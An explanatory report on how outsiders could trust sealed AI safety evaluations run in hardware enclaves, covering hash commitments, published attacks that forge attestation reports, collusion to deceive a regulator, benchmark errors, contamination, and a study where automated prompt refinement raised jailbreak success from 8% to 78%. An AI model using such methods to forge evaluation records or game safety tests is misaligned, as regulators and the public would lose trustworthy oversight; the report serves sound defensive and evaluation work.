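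An evaluator can learn more about secret weights than their identity by examining the model inside the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe an experiment in which Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, recorded the internal activity and replies of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The model took about a third longer to run with the enclave's protections than without them. Most of the slowdown occurred because the recording tool forced the processor to send instructions to the graphics chips one at a time, and encryption slows each exchange. An enclave could sign such findings alongside the hash if the developer agreed to publish them.

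### Committing to a secret test suite

Cryptographers call the published hash of a secret file a commitment. An outsider who can guess what the file contains can check the guess by hashing it.

A published hash can reveal the contents of a short file, because anyone can hash every possible version and find the one that matches. An answer key to ten multiple-choice questions with four options each has only 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible versions, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all within seconds. Nobody can do this to a secret model, because its weights contain billions of unpredictable numbers. A full suite of 1,000 original questions is also safe, but a short suite, a single question or an answer key may not be.

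The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the evaluator joins to the file before hashing:

*C* = H( *s* ‖ file )

Here H is the hash function, *s* is the salt, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. An attacker who guesses the file correctly would also have to guess the salt, which is not feasible if the salt is 32 random bytes. The evaluator keeps the salt secret until it reveals the file. It sends both the salt and the file to the enclave, which computes *C* from the questions it is about to use.

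If the evaluator chooses a new salt for each test, the same suite gets a new hash each time, and outsiders cannot tell that two developers faced the same questions. The evaluator can avoid this by reusing the salt until the suite changes.

With a single hash, the evaluator has to reveal the whole suite or nothing. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, allows it to reveal one question at a time. The enclave first hashes each question *q*<sub>i</sub>, together with its reference answer, its position and its own salt:

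*L*<sub>i</sub> = H( *i* ‖ *s*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *q*<sub>i</sub> )

It then joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. For a suite of four questions, the root is

H( H( *L*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *L*<sub>2</sub> ) ‖ H( *L*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *L*<sub>4</sub> ) )

The record contains the root in place of h(AD). To open question 3, the evaluator reveals the question, its answer, its salt, the hash *L*<sub>4</sub> and the hash of the first pair. The outsider computes *L*<sub>3</sub>, combines it with *L*<sub>4</sub>, combines the result with the hash of the first pair, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. The salts prevent the outsider from learning anything about the other three questions. A suite of 1,000 questions needs a tree of ten levels, so the evaluator reveals ten hashes, or 320 bytes, for each question it opens.

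After the run, the enclave can build another tree whose entries also contain the model's reply and the grade. Outsiders can then judge whether the grader was right about the questions they see.

### How much 50 opened items can establish

Suppose the regulator in the invented example asks the evaluator to open 50 of the 1,000 items, with their replies and grades. It finds that all 50 requests were dangerous and all 50 replies were graded correctly. It now wants to know how many of the other 950 items could have a harmless request or a wrong grade.

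If *K* of the 1,000 items are bad, the regulator sees none of them only if they all happen to be among the 950 that stayed closed. The probability is

P = (950/1000) × (949/999) × (948/998) × …

with one factor for each bad item.

| Bad items among the 1,000 | Chance that 50 random openings show none of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 50 | 7.2% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 57 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

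The usual standard is to reject an assumption if the observed outcome would have less than a 5% chance under it. By that standard, the regulator can rule out 57 or more bad items but not 56, so it is still plausible that up to 5.6% of the items are bad.

This matters because the reported rate of unsafe replies is low. In the worst case, all 56 bad items would be unsafe replies that the grader had passed as safe, which would raise the true count from 12 to 68 and the rate from 1.2% to 6.8%. To rule out even ten bad items by the same standard, the regulator would have to see 258 items, more than a quarter of the suite.

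The calculation also assumes that nobody could predict which items the evaluator would have to open. If the evaluator chose them, it could open 50 good ones, and if it knew the choice before the enclave computed the root, it could put the bad items elsewhere. The parties can avoid both problems by publishing the root and then deriving the 50 positions from the next number that a public randomness service issues. The regulator should count an item as bad if the evaluator refuses to open it.

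Once the evaluator opens an item in public, developers can train on it, so the evaluator has to replace it before the next test. Requests about weapons may be too dangerous to publish. The evaluator could show such items to the regulator alone, but then other outsiders would have to trust the regulator's account of them.

### The double-blind trials of 2024 and 2026

The organisations that have tried sealed evaluations used some of these methods, but mainly to protect each other's secrets.

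| | 2024 | 2026, with AVERI | 2026, with Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) |
| Questions | Five rows of the CAMEL-bio dataset | Unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark | Private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | Google Cloud |
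| Who received the output | The researcher who started the run | AVERI | Singapore's institute |

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial, which OpenMined ran with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and the five rows stood in for the institute's confidential data. Each side also prepared a mock version of its file, in the same format but with invented content, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real files. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the result.

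Both organisations signed the code, in effect signing a joint plan, and could review every recorded action in a shared log. But the signatures and log were for the participants. The 2024 account by Trask and colleagues gives timings but no hashes or score. If it had included the hash of GPT-2, anyone could have obtained the model and checked it. Trask and colleagues were studying how two organisations can agree on a computation, which did not require convincing anyone else.

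In 2026, the files were secret. Google's own server software ran the Gemini model inside the enclave. AVERI took its prompts from a set that MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Their suppliers had worked under non-disclosure agreements, and few members of the groups that defined the benchmark's hazards had seen the prompts.

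In the general procedure of Trask and colleagues, the evaluator receives aggregate figures, but AVERI received the replies themselves and graded them. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could not see either evaluator's prompts or the replies to them. It therefore could not have checked AVERI's grading. If it had signed a score, its signature would have shown that it accepted the score, but not that it had confirmed it.

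The evaluators could not inspect or allow-list all of the developer's code. For the allow-list to work, the team would have had to run Gemini using only layers from open-source libraries. They judged this too large an engineering task and left some of Google's proprietary functions in place. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew of this and accepted it. The enclave's operating system, a Google product, had a related weakness. Its source code is open, but nobody outside Google can reproduce a build because the process requires private signing keys. An outsider could at most have compared the operating system's measurement with the expected value published by Google.

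The technical report, OpenMined's account and the announcement by Isaac and colleagues contain no hashes, attestation report or joint signatures. OpenMined also refers readers to posts by AVERI and MLCommons, so the participants may have published more elsewhere. They could have published the measurements, the hash of the weights and a salted hash of the prompts without exposing either side's files. With those values, outsiders could have told whether a later test used the same model and prompts, but they would still have had to take the participants' word for what the uninspected code did.

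## When the hardware's signature can be trusted

An outsider who relies on the published hashes also relies on the chip, whose signature identifies the software that computed them. That signature shows that specified code ran on specified hardware only if several conditions hold:

- **The chip's keys have not leaked.** Anyone with a copy can sign a report about software that never ran.
- **The manufacturer certifies only keys inside genuine chips.** If it certified any other key, the holder could sign false reports that pass every check.
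- **The closed firmware is sound.** A flaw in it could let someone change a program after the chip has measured it.
- **The measurement covers everything that affects the run.** Otherwise a setting outside it could change the result.
- **The report covers the GPU as well as the main processor.** Large models do most of their computing on the GPU.
- **The machine has no known flaw that remains unfixed.**

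Designers of enclave protocols often take much of this for granted. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), for example, proposes using enclaves to certify properties of secret source code. The protocol assumes that the chip and the manufacturer's certificates are trustworthy, and its security analysis leaves out physical attacks.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers the origin of the keys the hardest part to accept. Whoever can certify a key can, in principle, produce a valid report for any measurement without having the chip. For most AI servers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia certify the keys. A commercial customer may accept this, because a manufacturer caught forging reports would lose much of its business. A foreign government has more reason to worry, and Gloria Z thinks an international treaty probably could not rely only on manufacturers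 based in one country.

The measurement can also be incomplete. If a program reads a setting that the chip did not measure, whoever controls the setting can change what the program does without changing the measurement. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed unmeasured inputs as a source of vulnerabilities.

Nvidia's GPUs have their own keys and certificates, so a complete report has to include a GPU report and tie it to the processor's. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a false processor report to present a different computer's GPU report as their own. They passed Nvidia's checks while running the work without any enclave protection.

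### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Intel's SGX enclaves protect a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Academic researchers have recently broken all three:

| Attack | Enclaves | Equipment | Access | Forged reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical | Yes |
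| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Physical | Possible for SGX, whose signing keys are at risk |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical | Yes for Intel, not shown for AMD |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, on EPYC Milan processors | None beyond the server | Control of the server's software and firmware | Yes, for any firmware version |

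Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack on Intel SGX, using second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they obtained a signing key within 45 minutes. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers.

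TEE.fail, from the same two American universities, extended WireTap to newer machines. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000. They extracted keys from Intel machines that Intel's verification system rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust, and with such a key they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. On AMD machines, they extracted keys that a program was using inside the enclave, but did not report obtaining the chip's attestation key.

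Someone forging a report for a sealed evaluation would fill in the measurement of the agreed software. The certificates would lead back to Intel, the firmware would appear current and the measurement would match, so an outsider could run every check and find nothing wrong.

Intel responded to the first two attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop people with physical access to the server. It does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. An optional setting on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the third attack. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update to the processor's internal code can change how current chips encrypt memory.

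AMD also considers these attacks out of scope and plans no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building an enclave-based network. Outsiders therefore cannot solve the problem by requiring the latest firmware. Intel advises anyone relying on a report to understand how well the machine is physically protected, but the standard report does not include this information.

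### Forged firmware versions on AMD processors

The outsider's check on firmware versions works only if old firmware cannot pass for new. In SEV-SNP, this depends on a secret root value in each chip. The firmware receives a value derived from it by repeated hashing. In simplified form, with *s*<sub>255</sub> as the root value:

*s*<sub>v−1</sub> = H( *s*<sub>v</sub> )

Firmware with security version *v* receives a signing key derived from *s*<sub>v</sub>. Someone who steals *s*<sub>10</sub> can hash it to get *s*<sub>9</sub>, but would have to reverse the hash to get *s*<sub>11</sub>.

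Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the root value on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They could then derive the key for any firmware version and sign valid reports with it. Their attack requires complete control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware. A cloud operator has both, and enclaves are supposed to protect users from the operator. Unlike the attacks of autumn 2025, this one doesn't require physical access.

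Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. For a record from a Milan server, a recent firmware version is no longer evidence that the report is genuine. The outsider has to trust whoever ran the server or ask for another run on different hardware.

### Why outsiders need different protection

The developer and the evaluator each have a secret to protect, so each has a reason to make sure that nobody else can open the enclave. An outsider wants only a true result, and if the developer and the evaluator hold the machine and agree to deceive the outsider, nobody present has a reason to stop them. In the invented example, they could extract a key from an Intel server and sign a record of 12 unsafe replies without ever running the model. They could also deceive the regulator without forging anything, for example by signing only the most favorable of several genuine runs.

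If only one party is dishonest, the honest one offers some protection, but a forged report can deceive that party too. A developer that hosted the machine and had its signing key could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave, and the evaluator might then send its secret questions to that computer.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts a key from their own server and makes the results appear to come from a trusted organisation's machine. The attacker doesn't need to compromise that machine, so even if a record names a reputable data centre, the chip's signature alone does not show that the enclave was there.

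Gloria Z thinks a country being checked under an international treaty could extract keys relatively easily, because it would hold the chips. It would also have far more money and expertise than the university researchers, who needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

### Who hosted the Gemini trial

In the August 2026 trial, Google's own cloud hosted the test of Google DeepMind's model, on a machine that combined Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU. Chuang and colleagues had forged TDX reports and used them to get around Nvidia's checks.

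Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. The TEE.fail results contradict this. They also weaken the assurance that an operator could break the guarantees only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer, since someone with physical access to the server can break them alone. The trial's report cites none of the 2025 attacks.

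None of this suggests that Google tampered with the trial. Google's data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a physical attack inside one would involve several people, any of whom might report it. The essay presents less noticeable methods as a greater concern. When a virtual machine starts on Google Cloud, the host supplies configuration data for which Google publishes no signed reference values. Malicious configuration data can compromise the machine, and one insider with the right privileges might be able to supply it.

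The guards and the insiders all work for Google. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute could reasonably accept that for a first trial. A foreign regulator that relied on a score from the same arrangement would be trusting one company as developer, host and verifier. An independent evaluator would not fully solve this, because a forged report could deceive the evaluator too.

### Independent hosts and proof of location

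The simplest remedy is to host the machine with a company that depends on neither party. That company would have to keep both parties away from the hardware and let inspectors confirm this. Some large cloud companies, including Google, also develop AI models, so the choice is limited. The developer must also be willing to send its encrypted weights to another company's building, where a physical attack could expose them.

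The outsider also needs evidence that the enclave ran at that host. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a method that compares the enclave's report with one from a second security chip, for which the cloud provider has issued a certificate. If the two reports match, the enclave was running on the provider's hardware. The provider becomes part of the trusted computing base, because it has to protect the server and issue certificates honestly.

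Intel has published a specification for a similar statement, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator declares that it controls a particular machine by signing an identifier that the machine's processor includes in its reports. According to the Ritual employee's essay, the supporting software had not yet shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Some blockchain projects send witnesses to inspect machines, but this takes too much work to do for every processor.

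Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which users accept reports only from listed processors, each known to be in a secure building. A regulator could keep such a list for official evaluations.

With each of these methods, outsiders have to trust whoever vouches for the location. In the Gemini trial, Google's signature on the attestation could also have been evidence that the machine was in a Google data centre. Such a signature would be more useful to outsiders if the model belonged to another company.

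### Repeating the run on different hardware

The parties could run the same test on several machines and publish all the results. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that adding operators makes a result harder to falsify but a secret easier to leak. One honest operator can expose a false result by reporting a different one. But every operator's machine holds a copy of the secret, so any dishonest operator can leak it.

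Suppose each of three hosts has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. The chance that all three are dishonest is

0.05<sup>3</sup> = 0.0125%

The chance that at least one is dishonest, and could leak the weights or the questions, is

1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup> = 14.3%

With a single host, both chances would be 5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation fails if one company controls all three hosts.

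Using chips from different manufacturers mainly protects against a dishonest manufacturer or a flaw in one company's design. To deceive the outsider, someone would have to forge reports from both Intel and AMD. This is less useful against a party that holds both servers, since researchers have forged reports from both companies' chips. Both servers might also contain Nvidia GPUs, and then the same company would have made the chips that do most of the computation.

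Repeated runs take more computing time, and the developer has to adapt its software to each kind of chip. Different chips can also give slightly different scores for the same weights, so the parties should agree beforehand how large a difference would count as a mismatch.

### Giving up secrecy for integrity

Outsiders need the computation to be correct, but they don't need the enclave to keep its contents secret. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) proposes an "exclave", a protected environment that guarantees only integrity. Its software holds no secrets, and the attestation key is kept in a separate part of the hardware. Even someone who could read all of the program's memory would not find a key to forge a report.

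Guo and colleagues developed exclaves for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. For each step, the hardware signs hashes of the input, the code and the output. An auditor can link these records to trace how the organisations produced the final model. In their prototype, training with exclaves took less than 10% longer than training without protection.

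An exclave would suit an evaluation in which the questions are already public and the developer hosts its own model, so the weights don't need to be hidden from the host. It would not suit secret questions, because the developer could read them. One compromise would be to run the secret test in an enclave first, then retire the questions and repeat the test in an exclave. The second run would give outsiders stronger evidence that the published score was correct, but the evaluator would need new questions for the next model.

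Exclaves still require trust in the hardware. Guo and colleagues give AMD's secure processor as an example of a suitable place for the key, but Shen and Qin have since extracted the root value from the secure processor in Milan chips. Intel says Battering RAM lets an attacker write to protected memory as well as read it. Someone who can change a program's data while it runs can falsify the result without stealing any key.

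### Hardware that several states could trust

A more ambitious solution is to build new hardware for the purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting an AI chip and a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor would monitor the data and instructions going in and out and sign statements about them. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the signing key.

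The design would be open source, so rival states could examine it, and they would monitor the supply chain together. These measures address physical attacks and part of the problem of trusting the manufacturer. But the states could not tell from a published design what a factory made, so they would still have to inspect production.

According to the proposal, several technical problems remain and early versions might have to compromise on security. Gloria Z cites projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips, as signs of progress. A related idea is to derive the signing key from tiny physical differences between chips, so that nobody has to put a key into the chip or store a copy. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one such project as a four-year programme. None of this would help an outsider with a record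 signed on today's servers.

### Records signed before a flaw became known

A manufacturer may revoke a chip's certificate years after an evaluation. The signature still matches the record, but it may no longer be good evidence that the record came from an enclave. Gloria Z recommends treating outdated firmware as insecure as soon as someone discovers and fixes a flaw. The user of a running service can then ask for a fresh report from an updated machine, but a finished evaluation can't provide one because its enclave has shut down and erased its contents.

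How much weight an old record keeps depends on when the key could have leaked:

- **The record has no public timestamp.** Anyone who later obtained the key could have produced the record and given it an earlier date, so the chip's signature is worth almost nothing.
- **The timestamp predates any plausible leak.** The record keeps most of its value, because nobody could have used the stolen key to create it.
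- **The timestamp predates the public announcement but not the discovery.** The outsider has to judge who could have known about the flaw at the time.

Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their attack on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. A record that the parties timestamped in March would predate the announcement, but at least Shen, Qin and AMD already knew about the flaw by then. AMD had also mentioned the underlying weakness in a 2021 security bulletin, without technical details, so somebody else may have found a way to use it earlier.

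Physical attacks cast doubt on an even longer period. The affected processors already had the weakness behind TEE.fail when they left the factory, but researchers described it only in October 2025. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod notes that someone could take a key from a second-hand processor months or years before it is installed and use the key later. Older records from these processors therefore need evidence of who had access to the machine before and during the run.

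Revocation can also make a genuine record look false. Intel's factory reset gives a processor a new identifier, which invalidates any earlier statement about who owned it. The parties should store the certificates, revocation lists and ownership statements that were valid on the day of the run and timestamp them together with the record. An outsider could then judge the record by the evidence that was valid at the time, and separately decide whether later discoveries change that judgement.

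The two parties' own signatures do not depend on the chip, so they remain valid as testimony. To replace the lost hardware evidence, the parties would have to repeat the evaluation on sound hardware, using files with the same hashes. A regulator could require the developer to keep the weights, and the evaluator to keep the questions, for as long as anyone relies on the record.

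## Whether the test suite measures what its name says

Even on sound hardware, an enclave produces the same evidence for a worthless test as for an excellent one. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example had filled its suite with crude requests that almost any model would refuse. Twelve unsafe replies would then be alarming, but the record would pass the same checks as it would with subtle requests.

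*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* lists problems that attestation does not rule out. The approved model may be badly calibrated or carry biases from its training data, hardware reports may be forged, and an application may contain hidden instructions that the filtering software fails to remove. The scoring rubric may also contain flawed criteria, in which case attestation proves only that the agency applied them consistently. In a sealed evaluation, the test suite and its grading rules take the place of the rubric, so outsiders need a reason other than attestation to think that both are good.

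### Construct validity

Nobody can directly observe a property such as safety or reasoning ability, so researchers give a model tasks and treat its score as a measure of the property. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about that property. The idea comes from psychology, where testers had the same problem measuring personality.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to solve school-level word problems, and the metric is the number of answers that exactly match the reference. In the invented example, the phenomenon might be safety with malicious users, the task is to reply to 1,000 dangerous requests, and the metric is the share of unsafe replies.

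A model can score well on a test suite without having the property the suite is named for. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of AILuminate, the safety benchmark that supplied the prompts for AVERI's 2026 trial. The paper also reports a side study of models that read images, in which some openly available models appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the requests. If such a model became more capable, it might comply with them.

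Researchers can test whether a suite measures what its name says by comparing its scores with those from other tests. The suite has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those from tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they do not correlate with those from tests of different properties. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks. An evaluator with a secret suite could publish these correlations without revealing any questions, if it had tested enough models.

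### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark creators attend to construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each one defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

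| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the property | 78.2% |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| The creators chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| The paper reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

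Of the papers that defined the property they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. Bean and colleagues give harmlessness as an example of a contested property. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about which replies to count among the 12.

The choice of test questions can also distort a score. Examiners use easy numbers when they write a mathematics exam for students without calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that if a benchmark reuses those questions, its score will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

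The review shows that acceptance at a leading conference is weak evidence of a benchmark's validity, but it does not show that half of all benchmarks are worthless. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They also coded what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never explained why. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

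### Errors in FrontierMath

A well-designed suite can also contain faulty questions. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of them private, although OpenAI, which funded the work, has access to a subset.

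On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the set's 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The update therefore affected 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by 11 May, reviewers using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. The final 42% is higher, though it may include less serious errors.

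backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news summary, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar. Someone who had used FrontierMath to compare models was therefore not badly misled. Someone who had used it to decide whether models had reached a particular level would have underestimated them. In a test of dangerous capabilities, errors of this kind would make a model look safer than it is.

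### Errors in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix faults in real software. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and it passes if its change satisfies automatic tests it cannot see. OpenAI compiled this version in 2024 from 1,699 older problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each one, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

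- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test looked for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected valid solutions that used another name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
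- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed. It corresponds to 82 of the 138 audited problems, or 16.4% of all 500 problems in the benchmark. The other 362 remain unaudited.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to the news summary site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

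### Finding the same faults in a secret suite

No hash would have revealed these errors, so somebody had to read the questions. Epoch AI's review shows that the owner of a private suite can do this itself. An evaluator that wants help from an AI model could run an open model on its own computers, because a commercial model's developer would receive the questions.

OpenAI's method is harder to repeat. Its engineers read the problems, the tests and the solutions that had failed. In a sealed evaluation, the developer sees none of the questions, and an evaluator that receives only an average cannot tell which replies failed. The evaluator can identify the failures if it receives every reply, as AVERI did. But the developer still cannot check the tests, even though it has good reason to look for ones that reject its model's correct work.

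A developer has no such reason to look for errors in its favour. OpenAI examined only problems that its model had often failed, so the audit could not show how often the tests accept wrong solutions. That kind of error matters more to the regulator in the example. Someone would have to review the 988 replies that the grader counted as safe to find any that were unsafe.

### Questions the model has seen before

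Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its questions or answers have entered a model's training data. A sealed run prevents new leaks, but it does not show that the questions were new to the model. The evaluator may have used them earlier through a developer's ordinary service, or a supplier may have copied them from a public source. Ghosh and colleagues asked their suppliers to record whether a language model had generated any part of a prompt. This matters to outsiders because the company running that model may have kept the text.

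OpenAI found contamination in models from three companies. It had GPT-5 question the three models about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the problem description and the fix, including line numbers.

How much such leaks raise scores is less clear. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems, or 6.2% of the benchmark, that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI does not report how many of the 31 successes depended on memory. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues cite a study in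 which scores fell significantly on newly written questions of the same kind. A study cited by Trask and colleagues found that the effect grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model, so outsiders cannot apply a standard correction.

If the requests in a safety test leaked, a developer could train its model to refuse those particular requests. The model would then give fewer unsafe replies on the test, but it might still help a user who phrased the same request differently.

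During the sealed run, an evaluator can look for leaks by showing the model the first half of each question to see whether it completes the rest, or by comparing scores on old and newly written questions. Bean and colleagues also recommend a canary string, a unique piece of text that the evaluator places in the test file. If the model can recite the string, it has probably seen the file, though it may have learned from the questions even if it can't.

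The order of events provides better evidence. If the developer publishes a timestamped hash of its weights before the evaluator writes the questions, those questions cannot have been in the training data. Outsiders could confirm that the questions came later if a public program generated them from a random number that did not exist when the developer published the hash. This works for arithmetic puzzles or simulated computer networks, but less well for realistic requests from malicious users.

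Questions a developer has never seen may still resemble ones it has trained on. AILuminate has an official set of 12,000 secret prompts and a practice set of the same size, which MLCommons gives to developers on request. Both sets were drawn at random from one pool, and suppliers could write several prompts as variants of one idea, so a developer that trained on the practice set could improve its official score without seeing a secret prompt. The benchmark's rules discourage techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to help detect them.

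### Sampling error in the invented example

With a valid suite and no leaks, the 1.2% in the invented example would still be an estimate. The evaluator could have written a different 1,000 requests and counted 8 unsafe replies, or 17. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. For rare events, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

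Here *p* is the observed rate of 0.012, *n* is 1,000, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. If evaluators repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the evaluator wrote only 250 distinct requests and phrased each in four ways, and the model treated all four versions alike. The 12 unsafe replies would then come from 3 of the 250 requests, and the interval would widen to between 0.4% and 3.5%. The regulator cannot tell from the hash which interval applies.

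### Mistakes by the grader

The grader may miss unsafe replies or raise false alarms about safe ones. If *m* is the share of unsafe replies that it misses and *f* is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, the estimated true rate is

( observed rate − *f* ) / ( 1 − *m* − *f* )

| Unsafe replies missed | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.2% |
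| 40% | None | 2.0% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

If the grader misses 40% of unsafe replies and raises no false alarms, the 12 it flagged are 60% of the total, so the estimate is 12 / 0.6 = 20 in 1,000, or 2%. With sampling error, the interval is about 1.1% to 3.5%, provided the regulator knows the miss rate exactly. A 40% miss rate is plausible, since Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested, missed 46% of the unsafe examples in ToxicChat.

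The table also shows how much a few false alarms matter when nearly all replies are safe. Wrongly flagging one safe reply in 200 would cancel out the effect of missing 40% of the unsafe ones.

Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's grader, which combines several language models, to miss as few unsafe replies as possible. Its errors are mostly false alarms, so it probably counts more unsafe replies than there are. The researchers consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and say it can be large enough for a result to span several of the benchmark's grades.

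Estimating the miss rate requires many unsafe replies that people have already judged. A random sample of 100 replies from the invented example would contain only one or two, so the evaluator would have to test the grader on unsafe replies from models that produce more of them. The grader might miss a different share of those replies. If it missed 20 out of 50, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from 28% to 54%. The estimate of 2.0% could then be from 1.7% to 2.6%, even before accounting for the sampling error.

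### Requests unlike those in the suite

These intervals describe only the kind of request the evaluator sampled. If every request is a single message in English, the data contain no information about long conversations or requests in Hindi, and a larger sample of the same kind would only narrow the intervals.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that the first version of the AILuminate test suite uses artificial single prompts and covers naive or moderately knowledgeable users. It does not cover experts who adapt their attacks to the model. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval refined its prompts automatically, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A low rate of unsafe replies to fixed prompts is therefore poor evidence of how a model would respond to determined attackers.

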